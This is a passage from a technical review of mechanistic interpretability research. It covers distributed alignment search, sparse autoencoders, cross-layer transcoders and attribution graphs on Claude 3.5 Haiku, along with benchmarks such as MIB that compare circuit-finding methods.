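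Probes trained on plain addition could read sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T) from the model, where n is the sum. These values place n on a circle that repeats every T numbers. The probes worked best for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7, 12 or 24, the periods of weekdays, months and hours. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answers to questions about weekdays, months and hours by changing the sine and cosine values, but they had to make the values ten times larger than normal. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP.

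### Sorting the inputs on which an alignment holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that an alignment is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by reusing the 2021 method, which links two inputs if they pass the test in both directions. They look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, to guard against groups that arise only by chance.

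In one test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS found a location that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 78%. "A and B" was false for nearly all the inputs in the group where it worked, so the answer was the value of C, and the location seemed to track C. They then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the whole formula.

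They then gave Gemma 2 2B ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and asked about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs had a link. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last, but failed for those in the middle. A classifier based on the model's internal features picked out inputs on which the IIA was 98%.

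The method can also make an alignment look better than it is. For the language attribute in RAVEL, multi-task DAS on Llama 3.1 8B had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages without representing language in general. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would pass the same test.

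## 2023 to 2025: learned features and the graphs drawn between them

DAS can find a direction only for a variable that the researcher has already named. With sparse autoencoders, which became popular in 2023, an algorithm first learns a long list of directions, called features, from the activations alone, and people then work out what each one stands for. By 2025 researchers at Anthropic were using such features to draw a graph of how a model reached its answer to a single prompt.

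### More concepts than dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this as a shortage of space. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons or dimensions, so it gives each concept its own direction but lets the directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), part of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Elhage and colleagues built small networks in which they could fully trace how polysemantic neurons arise. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, state the hypothesis as a formula:

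x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of concept i and vᵢ is its direction. There are far more concepts than dimensions, most strengths are zero on any one input, and the dot product of any two directions is small.

A model can fit three concepts into two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, at v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). A later component reads a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero.

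| Concepts present | Activation | Dot products with v₁, v₂, v₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

One concept alone comes through perfectly. Two together come through at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together. Both coordinates are also polysemantic, since the first changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them. Real models have much more room, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. (By 2026, some researchers thought that the field had overrated superposition.)

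### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of this kind, it should be possible to recover the directions by looking for a dictionary that describes each activation with very few entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with an encoder E and a decoder D:

- features: f = ReLU(Ex), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero
- reconstruction: x̂ = Df
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features above zero)

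Each column of D is one feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the number of active features. Since that number has no useful gradient, researchers train with a smoother penalty on the size of the activations instead.

In the example with three concepts, the activation (−1, 1.73) is concept 2 at strength 2. Its coordinates are two non-zero numbers, but a dictionary that contains v₂ can describe it with one. The penalty therefore pushes the dictionary towards the concepts' own directions, provided that the concepts are sparse.

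*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and some of the features appeared relevant to safety. That work also led to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model in which Anthropic had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge (Willison, 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*).

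These results made it plausible that a search without labels can find concepts in a large model. They didn't show that the features were the best description available, and on the RAVEL benchmark an SAE separated a city's attributes less well than DAS did.

### From describing activations to imitating MLPs

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not what the next MLP does with it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that an SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. The effect of one feature on another through the MLP therefore depends on the rest of the input.

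Their solution was to replace the MLP. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and W_dec z + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

Each transcoder feature has an input vector and an output vector, much like a neuron, but few features are active at once. The direct connection from one feature to a later one is the dot product of the first one's output vector with the second one's input vector, which doesn't depend on the prompt. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation.

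Circuits built from transcoders can still be long, because several layers in a row often contain near-copies of the same feature. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their alternative, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), lets a feature read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

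ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ D(k→ℓ) a(k), with k from 1 to ℓ

Here a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of the MLP output y(ℓ). The loss adds up the errors over all layers and includes a penalty on active features:

loss = Σ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature i's output vectors. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty approximates the number of active features. With a CLT, the seven Copenhagen features became features in the first layer only.

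### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used CLTs to trace how a model produces one token on one prompt. They mainly studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest CLT for this model had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The method has five steps.

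1. **Replace the MLPs with the CLT.** This replacement model is only a rough copy. For an 18-layer test model, the best CLT gave the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that left out prompts where the original was more than 80% confident.
2. **Add error terms.** At each layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's imitation of it on this prompt.
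3. **Freeze the remaining non-linear parts.** Hold the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation at their values from the actual run. The result, the local replacement model, now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. **Compute the edges.** With everything else frozen, features affect each other linearly. The edge from feature s to feature t is aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w adds up all the direct routes from s to t, including those through attention heads.
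5. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

Here is the fourth step for a feature that promotes the word "Austin", with invented numbers:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
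| Error terms | | | −0.3 |
| Total input to the "say Austin" feature | | | 3.4 |

The contributions add up exactly, as they do in direct logit attribution. But error terms have no incoming edges, so their contributions remain unexplained.

For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

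A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, if one node supplies 60% of a second node's input, and the second node supplies 50% of the output's input, that path has a strength of 0.3. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and causes a 20% drop in the share of the behaviour that the graph explains.

Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers have to group those with similar roles by hand, partly because dictionaries split concepts into narrow pieces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger CLTs made the features even narrower.

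The local replacement model is built to match the original model's output on the chosen prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and testing it requires interventions.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the answer "Austin". The graph contained a route for each. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted "Austin" together with features for saying a capital. The other ran more directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

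They fixed the groups and labels before changing the features in the original model. They inhibited a group by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values.

| Group inhibited | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" falls, "say a capital" barely changes | Capitals of other states |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" falls, "Texas" barely changes | "Austin" becomes less likely |
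| "Say a capital" | "Say Austin" falls | Words that are not capitals |

The researchers also took "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This works like an interchange intervention on a variable for the state, except that they found the variable by reading the graph rather than proposing it in advance. The swap also worked for some places that are not US states, but needed larger activations.

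The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model can use an intermediate state to choose its answer. It is weaker evidence about how much the ordinary answer depends on that step, since the direct route is also active and a strong enough intervention may override it.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break before the second line. These then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before looking for a last word that both rhymed and made sense.

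Several interventions supported this account. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem at each token position in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the last word. They then activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. The model also changed the words leading up to it. For example, a second line that had ended in "peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

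The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison, and when they were suppressed, the model wrote a phrase that led towards "habit" instead. These features were already active on the ordinary prompt, and suppressing them changed the line too. The effect is therefore less likely to come from a route that the model never normally uses, which activating a feature by hand could create, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy example. The main doubt is how common planning is, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

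### Addition, and how often the graphs help

In a third example, the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained two main routes. One estimated the size of the answer ("near 92"), and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Inhibiting "ends in 9" gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, but the graph for the original answer contained no such procedure.

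Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs explain only a small part of what the model did. For one disguised malware request, almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

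The interventions are also a weaker test of the graphs than they appear to be. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They held the MLP outputs fixed within that range, so any effect on features there automatically agrees with the graph. Changes in the model's final output are better evidence. In a broader test, a graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects that ablating one feature had on another. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the two models' responses differed more with every layer.

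Other groups soon took up the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied it to a Gemma model that processes images. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied it to image generators. In ten of their experiments, people compared images made with and without an intervention, not knowing which was which, a safeguard that the first case studies lacked. The search for cases was still selective, since it covered about 2,000 features and 150 graphs.

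### Explaining where a head looks

Freezing the attention weights leaves a large gap in attribution graphs, because they can't show why heads attend to particular words. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that word. Research on induction heads had answered that question for small models in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards in this respect.

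Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap in July 2025. A head's match score is x W_QK yᵀ, where x and y are the streams at the query and key positions. If an SAE describes x as Σ aᵢvᵢ and y as Σ bⱼvⱼ, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (vᵢ W_QK vⱼᵀ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

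Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations draw the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they trained an SAE on the stream at every layer and connected only adjacent layers. The drawback is that SAE features, unlike transcoder features, don't interact linearly through the MLPs.

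For the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues recovered both halves of the induction mechanism. At "Sally", heads matched features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" on the previous word, and copied over the information that this was an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, the model predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally". They had to change 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention. They suspect that other heads were compensating, as in the self-repair experiments.

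The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model was asked whether a banana was a particular colour, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another set did so if they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first retrieved the banana's colour and then compared it with the colour in the question. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently without working out the sum.

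A score for one position doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the softmax makes positions compete. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers its scores at other positions, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. There are also many pairs to inspect. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which queries and keys meet into a few low-dimensional parts, each tied to a concept. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention components to the graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

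### The right output by the wrong mechanism

An SAE describes a model's activations, and if its features are understandable and reconstruct an activation well, they are a valid description of what that activation contains. A transcoder replaces part of the model, which adds a risk because it can reproduce every output in its training data and still compute those outputs differently from the part it replaces. Olah (2025) built a very small example of this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which he presents as preliminary.

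The toy model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons per number are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data one repeated input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and outputs p, and its ordinary features for the first three numbers stopped responding to p. The sparsity penalty favours this memorised answer because it needs only one active feature on p, while the true mechanism needs three.

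Suppose the new feature has activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p this is 1, so the output is correct. If x₂ falls to 0.9, the feature falls to 0.9 and so do all three outputs:

| Input | True output | Output of the memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

An attribution graph would then falsely show that the first output depends on the second and third inputs. Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives as well as its outputs. At p, the true derivatives connect each output only to its own input, so using the memorising feature would increase the training loss. This training removed the feature in the toy example, but Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the derivatives.

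Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also leave out steps that the model computes. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute "exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of c and d is true". The first layer handles each pair, and a neuron in the second layer combines the results. With enough pressure towards sparsity, a CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs straight to the answer, even though the real network stops working when the second-layer neuron is deleted.

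The CLT's loss encourages this because the penalty increases little when an active feature writes to one more layer. With c = 1 in the penalty above, two features that each have activation 1 and write a vector of length 1 incur a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. One feature with the same activation that writes both vectors incurs a penalty of tanh(√2) = 0.89.

The same work found signs of skipping in real models. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the answer came from the first two layers. The Gemma comparison is weaker because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

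This bias tends to remove intermediate steps, so it can't easily account for the "Texas" features, whose effect Lindsey and colleagues also confirmed in the original model. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a CLT that skipped a step would produce that kind of edge.

### Days and months on a circle

SAEs and transcoders give each feature a single direction, but some concepts need more than one. Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional concept irreducible if no rotation or shift of the space can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they can be split into independent parts. The days of the week, arranged on a circle, are irreducible because each coordinate carries information about the other. For example, when the horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, the vertical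 one must be zero.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looks for concepts that a model represents in more than one dimension, by grouping sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructs. The plots showed circles for days of the week and months of the year in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Most of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2 had no shape the researchers could interpret, and they don't know whether that is because GPT-2 has few such concepts or because the method misses them.

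To test whether models use the circles, they asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, despite having the circles. Engels and colleagues then fitted a probe that places day number α at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

and moved the activation to the point for another day, with everything outside the circle set to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation at that token. Points off the circle worked too, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" even lay slightly towards Sunday.

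The circle that came from the SAE transferred better between layers than one fitted directly. Engels and colleagues fitted both at layer 8 of Mistral 7B and used them at layer 6. The logit difference, which is negative when the model favours the new day, was −2.32 with the SAE's circle and 0.03 with the directly fitted one.

These experiments show that the models read the starting day from a circle, but they do not show that the models find the answer by moving around it. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that Llama 3.1 8B does not find the answer this way.

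### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) followed a curved representation through a whole computation. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well, although it receives tokens without being given their lengths. It has to count the characters so far in the line, compare the count with the length of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

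A linear probe after the first layer predicts the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but the model's representation of the count spans several dimensions. In the CLT-like dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used, ten features each covered a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two were active at a time. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The researchers argue that this is an efficient compromise, because a separate dimension for every count would take up too much space, while a straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

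Ablating this subspace hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. For a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count that the model perceived. If μ(c) is the average activation at count c, they replaced the activation a by

a − μ(42) + μ(c)

at a point where the true count was 42. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

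The geometry also explains how the model detects the end of a line. If the current character count and the line width were points on a simple circle, at angles θ and φ, a head whose QK matrix rotates one of them by a fixed angle δ would give a match score proportional to cos(φ − θ − δ), which peaks when a particular number of characters remain. The model's curves are more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that work this way with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of how many characters remain. The model then represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

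The ten features and the curve describe the same representation. The features divide it into many pieces with many connections between them, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". But the features led them to the curve. They had first tried patching and probing without an attribution graph, and made little progress because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Drawing the curve also required a quantity they could measure for every token, which most concepts lack.

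## 2025 to 2026: comparing the methods and repeating their results

By 2025 researchers had many ways to look for a circuit or a variable, but in most papers they had tested their own method on tasks and metrics they had chosen themselves. They then built shared tests, reran the methods on new inputs to see whether the results held, and examined how precise the scores were.

### What to score a method against

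Researchers can train a transformer to carry out a task by a known mechanism and check whether a method finds that mechanism, much as Asiaee did with planted heads. The right answer is then certain, but the model may be tidier than one that learned from ordinary text. In an ordinary model, researchers can test whether a method's answer predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs. They can also test whether the method beats a simpler one on a practical task, such as steering the model's output.

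*MIB* relies mainly on interventions on new inputs. Its four tasks are the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and, as a check, a fifth that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit for the Mary and John task. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 small, for example, got only 6% of the multiple-choice questions right, so its circuits are scored only on the Mary and John task. A public leaderboard scores submissions on private test data. For the Mary and John task, these data contain names that are not in the public data.

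### Scoring circuits at every size

Any single circuit depends on an arbitrary choice of size, so MIB scores each method on a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. It uses normalised faithfulness, f, which is 0 if the circuit's logit difference matches that of the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model's. If k is the share of edges kept, two areas summarise the curve of f against k:

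- circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f dk (higher is better)
- circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk (0 is best)

Here are two invented methods, measured at only three sizes and joined by straight lines between the measured values:

| Method | f with no edges | f with half the edges | f with all edges | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

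Method A reaches 1.4 by leaving out components that make the right answer less likely. It scores better than Method B on CPR but worse on CMD. Which metric to use depends on whether a researcher wants to find the components that help the model (CPR) or explain everything the model does on the task (CMD).

The table below shows some of MIB's results. The last column shows the area under the curve for recovering the planted circuit's edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

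| Method | GPT-2 small, Mary and John (CMD) | Qwen 2.5, Mary and John (CMD) | Planted circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

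EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, did best on average across all tasks and both metrics. The version that blends activations instead of embeddings had similar CMD scores but takes longer to run.

Oddly, patching did much worse than an estimate of it in two of the three columns. The researchers used fewer examples for patching because it is slow. They also point out that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. But the learned mask, which considers many edges at once, didn't rank first either.

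The methods also rank differently on the planted circuit than in ordinary models. Information flow routes tied with EAP-IG on the planted circuit, although its circuits in ordinary models were far less faithful. EAP scored 0.78 on the planted circuit with average activations and 0.73 with activations from source inputs, but in GPT-2 small the averages gave a much worse CMD (0.29 against 0.03). MIB's own test ablates components with values from source inputs, which favours methods that do the same. One planted circuit is too few to settle which ranking is right, but a high place on the leaderboard doesn't establish that a method has found the true mechanism.

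### DAS, single coordinates and SAE features

MIB's other track tests how well a method finds a stated variable in the model's activations. One such variable is the carried 1 in an addition problem. If the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47, the source has nothing to carry, so replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). This track also uses the cities from RAVEL.

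DAS learns new directions for each variable. The other methods start with ready-made units and train a mask to select the ones that carry the variable. The units are single coordinates of the activation (which MIB calls neurons), principal components, or features from publicly available sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The table gives IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

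| Variable and model | DAS | Coordinates | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the right answer, Llama 3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carried 1, Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
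| Carried 1, Gemma 2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS has an advantage because it is the only method that builds its directions from the labels. The comparison between SAE features and coordinates is fairer, because both use the same kind of trained mask. SAE features were generally no better than coordinates, and often worse. They should have done much better, because nothing ties a concept to a single coordinate of the residual stream. The result doesn't show that single coordinates stand for concepts, though, because the mask can select many of them.

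*MIB* notes that this agrees with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering, where SAEs also performed poorly compared with simple methods. But these tests concern concepts researchers have already named. The best argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, which *MIB* doesn't measure. For example, features led Gurnee and colleagues to the curve for character counts.

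No method found good evidence of a carried 1, and the results for Gemma 2 were at chance. The models may encode it in a way that these methods miss, or they may not carry at all. (The attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku had no carrying step either.)

For the Mary and John task, the researchers looked again at the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which send both the repeated name and its position. The best division by whole heads assigned the position to three heads and the name to the fourth. DAS improved on this by looking for directions inside the heads, lowering the mean squared error of the predicted logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for the position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name.

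### What later entries added

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the edge scores from four methods. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, this raised the CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 but left the CMD at 0.03. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. This did well on most tasks but gave a CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall and that the best choice seems to depend on the metric.

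A high CPR score is also a strange goal, because a circuit can score highly while describing the model's behavior poorly. EAP-IG's circuits for Gemma 2 scored 3.20 on the Mary and John task, so on average they preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does. Such circuits do contain parts that help the model.

One team entered the variable track with a version of DAS that adds non-linear functions. In Llama 3.1, passing the rotated coordinates through a simple non-linear function raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70%. It did not improve the result for the carried 1 (53%, against 54% for DAS). A more complex version with a small neural network mostly did no better. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible functions may find variables that aren't in the model, a problem researchers had already met with large probes.

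### The same components for different tasks

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still explain a task poorly if the circuit changes from one input to the next, or if all other tasks give the same circuit. Li and Subramani tested for both problems. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared on at least half of these lists. They then did the same for individual MLP neurons. The table gives their results with EAP-IG.

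| Unit | Share of a typical example's list that is in the task's circuit (%) | Extra accuracy lost from deleting the task's own circuit rather than another task's (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9 | 29.4 |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are consistent but not specific, and circuits made of neurons have the opposite problem. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE features were about as specific as circuits made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

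Most of the overlap between tasks comes from MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani suspect that these components do general work that every task needs. If addition and science questions share most of their components, shared components look like weak evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Earlier studies had treated them as a sign that they do.

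There were exceptions. Deleting the components that were in the circuit for addition but not in the circuit for another task cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. By contrast, deleting the neurons found for the Mary and John task did not change accuracy on that task.

Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and a second method, relevance patching, had an overlap of 0.23.

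### Different edges for the same task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model saw five random words, a sixth, ten distractors and then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. The researchers ran ACDC, which prunes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used three fresh samples from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits in total.

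The circuits looked specialised by band. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference. A researcher who had only these diagrams might have concluded that the model uses a different mechanism for rare words.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others, so they were useful but not specific to their band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. When circuits were found from three samples of the same band in the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges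 appeared in all three, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples' test data as on its own.

Swapping activations led to the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from an input in a different band, the four larger models gave the source input's answer at least 94% of the time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and answer from memory after another. In these models, the circuits for the two cues differed in both their edges and their functions.

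However, circuits did not transfer perfectly between bands. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits from common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since rare words gave larger circuits. That seems plausible, because the same pattern didn't appear in a second task, on grammatical agreement, where rare words didn't consistently give larger circuits.

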